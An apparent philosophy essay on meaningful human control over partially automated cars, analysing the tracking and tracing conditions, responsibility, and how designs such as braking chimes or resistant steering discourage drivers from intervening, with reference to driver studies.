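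Suppose a pilot sees a collision coming but cannot avoid it, because the systems on board do not allow the right manoeuvre. The pilot has become "locked in" and may have no good option. Van den Hoven argues that pilots ought to check their work environment before entering it, or have someone else check it, to find out whether it will let them do what they ought to do. If this pilot could have checked and did not, responsibility for the collision traces back to that failure, just as the drunk driver's responsibility traces back to drinking.

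Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this duty to everyone who uses or operates such a system, and call it a "meta-task responsibility". A pilot's task is to fly safely, and the meta-task is to make sure beforehand that this will be possible.

A pilot cannot check everything alone and has to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. If one of these people has done their job badly, a pilot who checked properly may bear no responsibility for the resulting accident. Responsibility may instead trace back to those people or to the designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers and producers have a matching duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult, and arguably a duty to help with it.

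A user cannot check a system without knowing that it exists. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) recounts that two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and that the pilots did not know a new automatic control system was on board. It would make no sense to trace those crashes to a check that the pilots skipped.

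Car buyers have much less help than pilots. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance features in the cars on sale. Some also doubted that training could teach people to monitor automation well. If the examiners are right, the duty to check falls on individual buyers, many of whom do not know what to look for.

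The driver who hit the van could have made some useful checks on a test drive, such as pressing the brake pedal, hearing the chime and timing the half-minute it took to switch the automation back on. But a test drive would not have shown them that they would hesitate to brake after several months with the car. The manufacturer could have found that out by studying people who had driven the car for that long, and could have told buyers. If it never studied them, or did and didn't tell buyers, it made the most important check unduly difficult for drivers.

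### Whether the driver could have foreseen it

Vargas argued in 2005 that tracing has a problem with foresight. One of his examples is Jeff, a middle manager who has to lay off some employees and does it rudely, with no consideration for their feelings. This behaviour now comes naturally to Jeff, but he became a jerk on purpose as a teenager, because he had noticed that jerks were more successful with girls.

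Most people would blame Jeff for how he treats the employees. If his character now prevents him from doing better, tracing has to lead back to the decision he made as a teenager. But a teenager trying to be popular could not reasonably have foreseen a round of layoffs decades later, so the third part of the rule fails. Many habits and character traits begin with choices whose distant results nobody could have predicted. Either people are responsible for much less than we usually think, or tracing cannot explain why they are responsible.

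John Martin Fischer, who developed the theory of guidance control with Ravizza, and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that it matters how precisely we describe what Jeff had to foresee. He could not have foreseen these layoffs, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and Fischer and Tognazzini argued that this is enough. Similarly, a drunk driver does not have to foresee which pedestrian they will hit. If someone could not have foreseen even the general kind of outcome, they think the person may not be responsible, or may have had enough control at the time of the act, in which case we don't need tracing.

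Suppose that the driver who hit the van bought the car without knowing that it would dull their attention. They chose the car freely, and the purchase led to the later lapse, so the first two parts of the rule hold. On Vargas's side, one can say the buyer could not have foreseen an evening months later when they would look at a van and wait. The crash therefore does not trace back to the purchase.

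Fischer and Tognazzini's reply helps less here than it does with Jeff. The buyer did not need to foresee the van, only that the car would make them less attentive and that somebody might get hurt. But Jeff set out to become a jerk, so treating people badly was practically part of the plan, and everyone knows what alcohol does. The buyer, by contrast, wanted an easier drive. A warning in the manual may not have helped much. The Tesla manual quoted by Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, includes the instruction to "always drive attentively". A buyer could learn from this that the car needs their attention, but not that it will make attention harder to sustain.

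We could make the outcome foreseeable by describing it even more broadly, but this would make people responsible for almost any later lapse, however it came about. Anyone who buys a car, for example, can foresee that they may one day drive carelessly. The description has to allow for ignorance of the details but still include what was dangerous about this particular choice.

The people who made the car were much better placed than the buyer to foresee a crash. Calvert and colleagues review a large body of research in which drivers who only monitor a car lose awareness of their surroundings and react more slowly. They attribute this to how human cognition works rather than to the driver's choice. A designer who knew this research could foresee that some buyers would stop paying attention and that some of them would crash. By Fischer and Tognazzini's own standard, tracing therefore leads to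 the designer more easily than to the buyer.

The driver's choices after the purchase also matter. Perhaps in the second month they caught themselves daydreaming on a busy road, or noticed that they had let the car get uncomfortably close to a lorry to avoid the chime. From then on they had evidence of how using the car was affecting them, and they made each decision to keep using it in the same way with some foresight. However, attention fades gradually, and a driver who is no longer paying attention is less likely to notice. How to divide the blame between such a driver and the designers is a separate problem.

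### Grading how far a system satisfies the condition

So far a system has either satisfied the tracing condition or failed it. But people can understand a car more or less well, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a way to grade this, which they call an evaluation cascade. It covers four aspects of the system:

- A: the exertion of operational control, such as steering and braking
- B: the involvement of a human
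- C: that person's ability to understand and use the system
- D: that person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it

Aspects C and D correspond to clauses (a) and (b). The other two come first because there is no human control to assess unless something is operating the car and a human is involved.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues interpret aspect C to include practical skill ("know-how") as well as theoretical knowledge ("know-that"). This goes beyond clause (a), which mentions only understanding. The addition is sensible because a driver might be able to recite their car's limits and still be too slow to take over when it reaches one.

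An assessor then works through four steps:

1. Give every person who might be in control a score for each aspect, on a six-point scale with a maximum of 5.
2. For each aspect, keep only the highest score that anyone achieved.
3. Go through the aspects in order from A to D. At each one, compare its score with the score carried over from the aspect before, and carry forward the lower of the two.
4. Take the score that remains after D as the final grade.

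If we write A, B, C and D for the highest scores from step 2, the final grade is simply min(A, B, C, D).

The example is a dual-mode car, which either a person or the automation can drive. It was fairly easy to establish who or what, if anything, was exerting operational control, so the carried score was 5 after aspect A and 4 after aspect B. It fell to 2 at aspect C because the people involved poorly understood how the system works and what it does in practice. It stayed at 2 after aspect D, giving a final grade of 2 out of 5.

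The average of those four numbers would have been 3.25, which looks respectable. Taking the lowest score prevents a car from making up for its users' ignorance by being very easy to steer. The disadvantage is that a low score early on hides whatever comes later. Once the carried score had dropped to 2, it would have stayed there even if everybody involved had understood their moral responsibility perfectly. Anyone who wants to improve the car therefore needs the separate scores as well as the final grade.

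Step 2 has a more serious fault. It takes the highest score for each aspect separately, so the scores for understanding the system and for understanding one's responsibility may come from different people. Suppose that, for the autonomous weapon, the programmers score 5 for understanding the system and 1 for understanding their responsibility, the commanders score 1 and 5, and aspects A and B both receive a 5. The weapon then gets a perfect grade, with a 5 for every aspect, even though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this case to show how a system can fail the condition.

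The assessor can easily fix this by first taking the lower of C and D for each person, and then taking the highest of those results. The programmers and the commanders each get 1, so the weapon also gets 1. This rule could not raise the dual-mode car's grade, but it could lower it if the people who understood the car best were not the ones who felt responsible for it.

All of these scores depend on an assessor's judgement. Another approach is to ask the drivers. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants drove with partial automation and, after each trial, answered seven questions about their experience of the interaction on a scale from 1 to 10. They also rated their control, responsibility and safety after driving manually, as a baseline. These ratings are useful evidence about clause (b), since a driver who does not feel responsible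 will probably say so. They are weaker evidence about clause (a), because someone who wrongly believes that their car brakes for every obstacle might give themselves a 10 for control.

Suryana describes meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than an end-state. This suits a graded measure, because a designer can use the measure to compare two versions of a car without deciding what score is good enough.

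### How tracking and tracing come apart

A system can satisfy either condition without the other. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) explores this with truck platoons, in which trucks drive close together in a line and those behind automatically follow the one in front.

In one hypothetical case, three trucks approach roadworks that block their lane. The leading driver expects the automation to change lanes, begins to doubt it, and swerves around the roadworks at the last moment. The swerve is too sharp for the two trucks behind to copy, so their automation hands control back to their drivers, leaving them 1.5 seconds to react. Both trucks crash into the roadworks. In a simulator experiment that Calvert and colleagues cite, professional truck drivers needed two to three seconds on average to take over, even when they had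 been monitoring the system.

Calvert and colleagues conclude that nobody in this case satisfies the tracing condition. The leading driver misunderstood the automation, the drivers behind were physically unable to respond, and the designers had not built the system for this situation. But they judge that the platoon largely satisfied the tracking condition, because it was taking everyone where they wanted to go and the emergency manoeuvre was outside its design limits. That judgement is generous, because a blocked lane is an obvious reason to change lanes and the trucks did not respond to it.

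A different example separates the two conditions more clearly. Suppose a town runs a driverless shuttle whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The shuttle stops for pedestrians and gives cyclists plenty of room, and would do so in any situation it is likely to meet. But nobody still involved knows what it can and cannot do, and each official assumes that some other department would answer for an accident. The shuttle tracks the right reasons, but it fails the tracing condition because its behaviour doesn't lead back to anyone.

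The reverse happens in Calvert and colleagues' other case. Five trucks are heading for a seaport when the leading driver takes an early exit to avoid possible road closures and ends up stranded in a suburb. Some of the drivers behind grab the wheel in time to stay on the planned route, and the rest are carried along. The leading driver knew that the other trucks would follow and could expect to answer for the decision, so the tracing condition is satisfied. The platoon tracked the leading driver's reasons but not the following drivers' plan to stay on the route, and it responded to those drivers only if they took over the steering.

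Both conditions can also fail together. Calvert and colleagues (2020) conclude that this happened in three real crashes of partially automated cars. The cars did not brake for what was in front of them, the drivers could not monitor as well as their role demanded, and the manufacturers knew the cars' limits but did not seem to regard themselves as answerable.

The driver who hit the van belongs in the bottom row of the table below, since the car did not respond to an obvious reason to brake. Which column they belong in is less clear, because it depends on whether the driver or somebody at the manufacturer was in a position to understand both what months of chimes and delays would do to a person's braking and that others might hold them to account for it.

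| | Tracing condition met | Tracing condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking condition met** | A fighter pilot fires a guided missile at a distant aircraft. The missile goes where the pilot has reason to send it, and the pilot knows what it can do and expects to answer for the result. | A town's driverless shuttle responds well to pedestrians and cyclists, but nobody still involved understands its limits or expects to answer for it. |
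| **Tracking condition not met** | A platoon leaves the planned route against the following drivers' reasons, but the leading driver understands the system and expects to answer for the detour. | A partially automated car does not brake for an obstacle. Its driver cannot monitor it well enough, and its designers know its limits but do not see themselves as answerable. |

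## Being able to intervene and being discouraged from it

The driver who hit the van could have braked. Their foot and the pedal both worked, and they saw the van in good time. But "could have braked" covers several things, and a design can weaken one of them without affecting the others.

### Ability, opportunity, inclination and use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two equally well-trained tennis players. One is standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet. The other is miles from the nearest court and has neither. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving, while the second lacks the opportunity.

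A player with the ability and the opportunity may still not feel like serving, and whether she actually serves is a further matter. For a driver who ought to brake, this gives four things to keep apart:

- Ability: the driver has the skill and the physical and mental capacities to brake.
- Opportunity: the driver is at the controls, can see the obstacle, has time to react, and has a pedal that works.
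- Inclination: the driver is more or less likely to brake once they have noticed the reason to.
- Use: the driver brakes.

Suppose that three cars each hit a van. The first case is one of inability, because the driver is having a seizure and temporarily cannot press the pedal, though it is within reach. The second is a case of lockout. The driver presses the pedal and nothing happens because the car has disabled it, as John's car did when he tried to drive past the wreck, so the driver has the ability but not the opportunity. The third is a case of discouraging design, in which the driver with the chime and the half-minute delay has both the ability and the opportunity but has become less inclined to use them.

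A record of the cars' speeds would look the same in all three crashes. To tell them apart, we have to ask what would have happened if the driver had acted differently or the car had been designed differently. The second driver's car would still have hit the van if the driver had tried harder, but the third driver's car would have stopped if the driver had tried at all. If engineers had removed the chime and the delay beforehand, only the third driver would have become more likely to brake.

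Many philosophers have accepted the "conditional analysis" of ability, which holds that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Keith Lehrer gave a well-known counterexample in 1968. Someone offers him a bowl of red sugar balls, and he would take one if he chose to. But he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, and it makes him unable to choose one. He is therefore unable to take one, even though he meets the analysis's condition for being able to.

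The driver's reluctance is much milder than the aversion in Lehrer's case. They had braked before, disliked the result, and could have put up with it again. But Lehrer's case shows that an aversion can grow until it makes a person unable to act. A pedal that gave a severe electric shock might produce such an aversion, though a chime probably would not.

Research on human oversight of AI also treats inclination as something an overseer needs. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), people oversee a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, epistemic access to the situation (roughly, enough knowledge of it), self-control, and intentions that fit their role. Someone who meets the other three conditions but is unwilling to make the necessary effort is not an effective overseer. By this standard, the driver having the seizure lacks self-control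 and the locked-out driver lacks causal power. The discouraged driver comes closest to failing on intentions, although "unwilling" is harsh for someone who intended to drive safely and had only come to dislike one part of doing so.

A system's design can make a person less willing to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, lists willingness as part of the overseer's capability, and lists the effort and cost of intervening separately, as part of whether an intervention is feasible. In the driver's case, the half-minute delay is a matter of feasibility, and it caused the reluctance, which is a lack of willingness. An assessor who recorded only the reluctance might recommend replacing the driver instead of the pedal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make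 suitable intentions more likely. If so, frustrating work can presumably make them less likely.

### Capacity and fair opportunity

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a person deserves punishment only if they had the normal capacities for obeying the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". John Gardner, in an introduction to Hart's essays on punishment, explains that Hart based this on the rule of law. People need to be able to find out what the law requires and take it into account in their plans. Someone who had no way of knowing that they were about to break a law had no fair warning, so punishing them is unfair for much the same reason as punishing them under a secret or retroactive law.

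The driver knew to expect the chime because they heard it every time they braked, but they had much less warning of how hearing it for several months would affect them.

Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, develop Hart's idea into a general account of moral and criminal responsibility, in which a person is responsible for a wrong only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Fair opportunity has two parts. The first is normative competence, the cognitive capacity to recognise that something is wrong and the volitional capacity to act on that recognition. The second is situational control, which a competent person can lose through no fault of their own. Their main example is duress, as when someone drives the getaway car in a robbery because the robbers have threatened their family.

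Duress excuses a person only when the pressure is more than we could expect anyone to resist. Under the Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal statutes, the pressure must be so strong that "a person of reasonable firmness" would have been unable to resist it. The chime falls far short of that standard, so it would not give a driver a duress defense.

Brink and Nelkin think that competence and situational control both come in degrees, and that responsibility therefore does too. They also consider a version of their account in which the two interact. Adolescents are worse than adults at resisting peer pressure, so the same pressure might partly excuse an adolescent but not an adult. Similarly, a penalty that wears down a tired commuter might have little effect on a professional test driver. On this view, a design that discourages intervention still leaves the driver an opportunity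 to avoid the crash, but a less fair one. How much less fair depends on the penalty and on who is driving.

The driver's false belief that the car was about to brake is harder to fit into Brink's theory. It does not show that they lacked the capacity to recognise danger, and nobody pressured them to believe it. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that the theory fails to account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. The driver's mistake was about a fact rather than about right and wrong, but it raises a similar difficulty. Most people would blame a driver who waited because of months of misleading experience less than one who waited out of laziness, even if both had the same capacities and opportunities.

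### Whether the whole system still tracks reasons

Whether a design that discourages people from intervening violates the tracking condition depends on what counts as the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the driver and the display as well as the software.

Imagine two cars with identical sensors and driving software. The first has the chime and the delay, and the second lets the driver brake and resume without either. The software responds to reasons equally well in both cars. But when it misses a van, the driver of the second car usually corrects it, while the driver of the first often does not. The designers of the first car have therefore reduced tracking, because the car and its driver together respond to fewer of the reasons to brake.

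If any motive counts as a reason, the system tracked the driver's reason for not braking, which was to avoid the chime. This is a weak defence of the system if tracking concerns good reasons, as Veluwenkamp argued, because avoiding a noise is trivial next to avoiding a crash. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale doesn't support the defence either, since wanting to avoid the chime is a proximal reason that conflicts with the driver's more distal plan to get home safely.

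A design that discourages drivers from intervening reduces tracking, but it does not necessarily violate the tracking condition, because tracking comes in degrees and somebody has to set a threshold. If the automation almost never failed, the driver's corrections would add very little, and the system might meet the condition without them.

### How much a driver's reluctance matters

An invented example shows how the parts combine. Let *a* be the proportion of situations calling for braking in which the automation brakes by itself. Let *d* be the chance that the driver notices when it has failed to, and *e* the chance that a driver who has noticed then acts. The whole system responds correctly when the automation works, or when it fails and the driver both notices and acts:

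responsiveness = *a* + (1 − *a*) · *d* · *e*

Suppose *a* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.8. In a car that is easy to correct, *e* might be 0.9. After months with the chime and the delay, *e* might be 0.3. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 situations that call for braking. It also includes a third car, in which the manufacturer has kept the chime but improved the automation, raising *a* to 0.98.

| | Automation fails to brake | Driver notices | Driver acts | Nobody brakes |
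|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to correct** (*a* = 0.95, *e* = 0.9) | 50 | 40 | 36 | 14 (1.4%) |
| **Discouraging** (*a* = 0.95, *e* = 0.3) | 50 | 40 | 12 | 38 (3.8%) |
| **Discouraging, with better automation** (*a* = 0.98, *e* = 0.3) | 20 | 16 | about 5 | about 15 (1.5%) |

The chime raises failures from 1.4% to 3.8%, although the software is no worse and the drivers are just as observant. Even after the manufacturer removes three-fifths of the automation's errors, the car with the chime still fails slightly more often than the original car without it. To match the original car's failure rate, *a* would have to reach about 98.2%.

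The failure rate is (1 − *a*)(1 − *d* · *e*), so with these values of *d* and *e*, the chime makes failures about 2.7 times as common however good the automation is. Better automation reduces the number of extra failures but not this ratio. Discouragement does more harm when *d* is higher, because drivers notice more of the errors they could correct. If drivers noticed only a fifth of the automation's errors, the chime would raise failures from 41 to 47 in every 1,000, because even a willing driver would have few chances to help.

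The formula assumes that the car ought to brake in every situation, that all failures are equally bad, and that a driver who acts always does so in time. It ignores needless braking. It also treats *d* and *e* as fixed when *a* changes, which is probably the least realistic assumption. The research that Calvert and colleagues reviewed suggests that people who only monitor a car become less aware of the road, and better automation gives them more time to only monitor. If *d* fell to 0.5 as the automation improved, the third car would have 17 failures instead of 15. An average value of *d* may also be too high if the obstacles that confuse the sensors, such as a grey van at dusk, are also hard for people to see.

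### Whether tracing requires motivation

It is less clear whether a system that discourages intervention meets the tracing condition, because the condition's formal clauses require only understanding, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's commentary also requires motivation to prevent harm.

Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer has studied people who have driven the car for months. She knows that the chime makes them slow to brake, and she accepts that others may blame her for it. Under the formal clauses, the car satisfies the tracing condition, and it would still do so if she doubled the chime's volume. On this reading, a manufacturer that knowingly discourages drivers from intervening does better than one that does so by accident, because the second may have nobody who understands how the car affects its drivers.

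That result is strange, though not absurd, since there is at least somebody to blame if the car crashes. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want more than this from the condition, and its formal clauses alone do not provide it.

These clauses may also be harder to separate from motivation than they look. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than those who had one. Both perceptions matter to whether people see themselves as answerable. The participants without a meaningful choice were closer to the locked-out driver than to the discouraged one, and feeling less knowledgeable is not the same as knowing less. Still, the experiment suggests that designers should not assume they can change how much a person can influence events without changing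 how that person sees their own role.

If we take the commentary literally instead, the driver no longer satisfies the condition, because the design has worn away their motivation to brake. The engineer might satisfy it in the driver's place. She cannot brake for a van on a particular evening, but she can remove the chime, and if she is motivated to, somebody in the chain is ready to prevent harm. If she knows about the problem and does nothing, the system fails the condition.

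This reading is too strict, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the case of the commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon in an unlawful attack satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions. The commander is certainly not motivated to prevent the harm. If tracing required good motives, anyone could take a system outside meaningful human control by not caring what it did.

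A reading between these two is better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designing for tracing means making sure people are "technically and psychologically capable of complying with their tasks". They also want designers to gather evidence about whether drivers can reasonably be expected to do what the design requires of them. This suggests that the design must leave an ordinarily conscientious person motivated to do their part, whatever the motives of its actual users. The weapon used in the unlawful attack meets this requirement, because its design did not make the commander callous. The car does not meet it if ordinary drivers become reluctant to brake after a few months with it.

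This test resembles the one for duress, in which a court asks whether the pressure was so great that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted it. But a design can fail this test with far less pressure than would excuse anyone, because the designer should ask whether many reasonable people will give in. A manufacturer can measure this by comparing how often people correct the automation in their first week and in their sixth month.

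Under the formal clauses alone, the case against the car rests on tracking. Under the intermediate reading, the same fall in *e* counts against the car twice, because it makes the system less responsive and shows that the designers asked people to do something the design made them less likely to do. This reading fits more of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say, but they never state it as a condition, so a manufacturer could fairly complain of being held to it without notice.

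### "But the driver could have braked"

One objection is that the driver was in control because they could have acted. On this view, the driver chose to wait, and people are responsible for their bad choices.

Brink and Nelkin offer good support for this, insisting that responsibility depends on having the relevant capacities, not on using them. We do not excuse weak-willed people for failing to do what they knew they should, and if responsibility required people to use their capacities properly, nobody would ever be responsible for doing wrong.

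Evidence that the design strongly influenced the driver does not refute the objection either. In *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, Brink discusses an experiment in which the psychologists Darley and Batson sent seminary students to give a talk. On the way, each student passed someone slumped in a doorway who seemed to need medical help. Of the students who thought they were early, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. This is a larger proportional drop than the one in the invented example, yet Brink argues that in ordinary cases like these there is little reason to deny that people are responsible. Students who were late for a talk still had the capacity to stop, just as a driver who hears a chime still has the capacity to brake.

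One possible answer is that a driver who rarely brakes has lost some of the capacity itself. Fischer and Ravizza require a person to recognise reasons fairly regularly, but to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. They argue that someone who can act on a reason in one case can do so in any. If so, our driver could have braked for the van, since they would presumably have braked for a child. Brink and Nelkin reject the argument. Someone with severe agoraphobia might leave the house only to escape imminent death, and this hardly shows that they could leave it to go shopping. They think that responsibility requires a person to act on good reasons regularly, and that it may be best to judge this by situations with comparable obstacles.

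For the driver, these would be situations in which braking triggers the chime and the delay. A driver who brakes in three out of ten of them does not obviously brake "regularly". But Brink and Nelkin deliberately leave that word vague, and they would want to know whether such a driver can't brake or merely won't. A low rate of braking is compatible with either, so it is safer to concede that the driver kept the capacity and deserves at least some of the blame.

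The concession does not establish that the car was under meaningful human control. Whether a person had a capacity helps to settle whether we may blame them, but a system's tracking of reasons depends on what it does across many situations, and so on how often people use the capacities they have. Suppose a swimming pool's lifeguards are all excellent swimmers but hardly ever enter the water, because the management makes them fill in a long form each time. The pool is badly guarded, even though each lifeguard who watches someone drown is to blame.

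We blame a drunk driver for a crash even though we do not think they had the car under control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also treat the drunk driver as blameworthy, and as having less control than they ought to have, which exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A person can therefore be responsible for an outcome without having been in control when it happened.

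The objection does refute a different claim, that discouraging designs always create responsibility gaps. If the driver and the manufacturer are both partly to blame, there may be no gap. Meaningful human control can still fail, because it requires both tracking and tracing, and a car that doesn't stop for a van can fail the tracking condition even when someone is to blame.

### When discouraging people is good design

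A designer might rightly object that many interventions are mistakes and that good design sometimes discourages them. Abbink and colleagues describe an extreme case, a car that keeps an impaired driver from interfering, but milder ones are common. Airline pilots, for example, habitually defer to the collision avoidance system, and one who overrides it on a hunch may steer into the path of the aircraft it was avoiding.

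The tracking condition also doesn't forbid designs that discourage intervention, since the reasons a system must respond to need not be the operator's. Discouraging a pilot from acting on a hunch can make the whole system more responsive to everyone's reason to avoid a collision.

The case for discouraging intervention depends partly on how much harm needless interventions do. In the invented example, the chime caused 24 extra failures in every 1,000 situations that called for braking. Suppose that over the same period it also prevented 240 cases of needless braking. The chime would reduce harm overall only if needless braking were, on average, more than a tenth as harmful as failing to brake for an obstacle. That is unlikely in a car, where needless braking sometimes leads to a collision from behind but usually causes a delay of a few seconds. When an airliner is coordinating with another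 to avoid a collision, a needless override could be as bad as the failure it was meant to prevent.

It also matters which interventions the design discourages. The pilots' default allows justified exceptions, because policies cover when they should override the system. The chime sounds every time the driver touches the brake pedal, whether for a van or a shadow, so it discourages useful and useless braking alike.

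Silencing the chime whenever the car detects an obstacle would help least when the driver is most needed, because if the sensors miss the van, the chime will still sound when the driver brakes. The discouragement would depend on the same detection system whose errors the driver is there to correct. A manufacturer that wants to discourage only needless braking needs an independent way to identify it. Without one, it has to stop discouraging braking altogether.

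With the chime, the carmaker also punishes drivers for doing what it told them to do. It tells them to watch the road and correct the automation, and relies on those corrections to make the car safe enough to sell. The airliner doesn't have this problem, because its pilots are told and trained to defer, and can explain afterwards that they deferred because they were supposed to. The carmaker has no good reason to punish drivers for braking while it still depends on them to brake. If the automation could do without the driver, the carmaker could defend the chime by publishing the failure rate and accepting responsibility for the braking.

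## How partial driving automation discourages drivers from intervening

The loud chime and the driver who hit the van are invented, but some real cars do make drivers switch the automation back on after braking. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared partial automation from Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan. In all four systems, pressing the brake pedal switches the automation off completely until the driver switches it back on by hand. Pressing the accelerator overrides it only until the driver releases the pedal. A driver who dislikes the interruption therefore has a small reason to speed past a hazard instead of slowing down for it.

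Most of what discourages drivers from intervening is hard to see. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and someone who seldom does a job gets worse at it. As a result, better automation leaves people less prepared for the failures that remain. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, credit Bainbridge with showing that automation can reduce engagement, encourage overdependence and erode manual skill. Studies of drivers offer good evidence of lost engagement and overdependence, but much less of eroded skill.

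In the earlier formula, some of these effects lower *d*, the chance that a driver notices the automation's error, and others lower *e*, the chance that a driver who has noticed it acts.

### Watching instead of driving

Partial automation takes over steering and speed and leaves the driver to watch. Suryana and colleagues cite research on "mental underload", which suggests that people have less attention available when a task demands less of them, although some drivers say automation frees up their attention for the road. An underloaded driver notices fewer errors, and so loses meaningful control before considering whether to intervene.

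The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, studied volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 on ordinary roads with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, after a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

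The same car also had adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. Drivers were less likely to be disengaged when they used only cruise control than when they drove manually. This suggests that disengagement depends on which task the automation takes over, since a driver who still has to steer has to keep looking at the road.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a follow-up led by Ian Reagan of IIHS, suggests that drivers' attention does not always fade gradually. Volvo updated the software twice during data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The last group, who drove after Volvo had improved both the lane centring and the attention reminders, were highly distracted and often drove hands-free from the beginning. In one of the groups, drivers were distracted more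 than 30% of the time, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

The study can't show whether better automation is why the last group was less attentive, because the researchers had also changed how they recruited volunteers and chose people who drove a lot for this group. Those drivers may have spent more time on the kind of road where the automation works well, or may have been more inclined to multitask.

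### Relying on a car that performs well

A driver can be wide awake and still expect the car to deal with whatever happens. This expectation comes from experience, because each time the car handles something by itself, the driver gets a little more evidence, most of it accurate, that intervening is unnecessary.

Suryana's dissertation draws on interviews with Tesla users that show how this works. Researchers interviewed 103 people who had used both Autopilot, which drivers used mostly on highways, and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) Beta, which also handles city streets. Two studies compared 99 of these interviews with the conditions for meaningful human control.

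Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) looked only at tracking in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. In 50 of the passages in which drivers talked about safety, the car had not done what the driver had reason to want. The driver felt unsafe in 37 of these passages and safe in the other 13.

Some of those 13 had a sensible explanation. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override any sudden braking. Others felt safe because they thought the car knew better. One driver did not understand some of the car's lane changes, but the new lane turned out to be faster so often that the driver stopped thinking it was a coincidence. This second attitude is more worrying, because a driver who takes surprising behaviour as a sign of the car's better judgement has lost the main clue that something is wrong.

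The 2025 study by Suryana and colleagues also assessed tracing, asking whether drivers stayed alert with their hands on the wheel, were ready to take corrective action, and accepted responsibility for the car. The drivers who discussed responsibility agreed that it was theirs. Readiness was much less consistent, and 28 drivers linked it to which system they were using. They described themselves as always ready to take over with FSD Beta, which they thought made more mistakes, but said they let their guard down with Autopilot. One said they were "enjoying the ride versus driving".

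Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers became less prepared to intervene as they became more confident, and that neither system fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control. In a proposition attached to the dissertation, Suryana goes further and argues that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews support a weaker claim, that these drivers still said they were responsible when they felt safe but did less to act on that responsibility.

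Suryana and colleagues assessed tracing using criteria from Tesla's instructions to drivers, and they treated the driver as the responsible person because Tesla does. However, a designer could also satisfy the tracing condition. The study therefore shows that many drivers did not do what Tesla asked, but not that the condition's formal clauses failed. The drivers' behavior is a problem for the intermediate reading of tracing, which requires the design to leave ordinary people motivated to do their part.

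The sample may also understate how much drivers relax with Autopilot. Tesla chose FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, and the researchers recruited them through online Tesla groups. Owners less careful than these enthusiasts may well relax more.

### When the driver turns the wheel

Steering is often the quickest way to correct a car with partial automation. Designers commonly make the wheel resist the driver's steering or make lane centring switch off in response, and either choice can discourage drivers from intervening. In 2020, IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* criticised both. It said that Autopilot "discourages active driver participation" by cancelling lane centring after a minor steering adjustment, and that several other systems resist the driver's steering even when it poses no danger.

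A steering wheel that resists the driver makes each correction take more effort. It may also make drivers doubt themselves, since they can't easily tell whether the car is pushing back because it has detected something or because it is keeping to the centre of the lane. Control is lost after the driver has noticed a problem and begun to steer, but before the steering takes effect. Mueller and colleagues report that people complain of systems "fighting" them. Some manufacturers make the resistance strong at first, then let it drop quickly as the driver keeps turning.

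There is less evidence that resistance in the steering wheel stops people from steering. Drivers prefer gentle corrections, and resistance made them feel less in control in the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. But drivers can dislike resistance and still steer against it, and Mueller and colleagues did not test resistance in their survey.

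Between August 2023 and March 2024, researchers compared two lane-centring designs by surveying 1,260 American owners who regularly used partial automation, about 315 for each manufacturer. In the Ford and Nissan systems, lane centring stayed on when the driver steered within the lane. In the Tesla and GM systems it switched off, although GM's could come back on by itself once the driver had re-centred the car.

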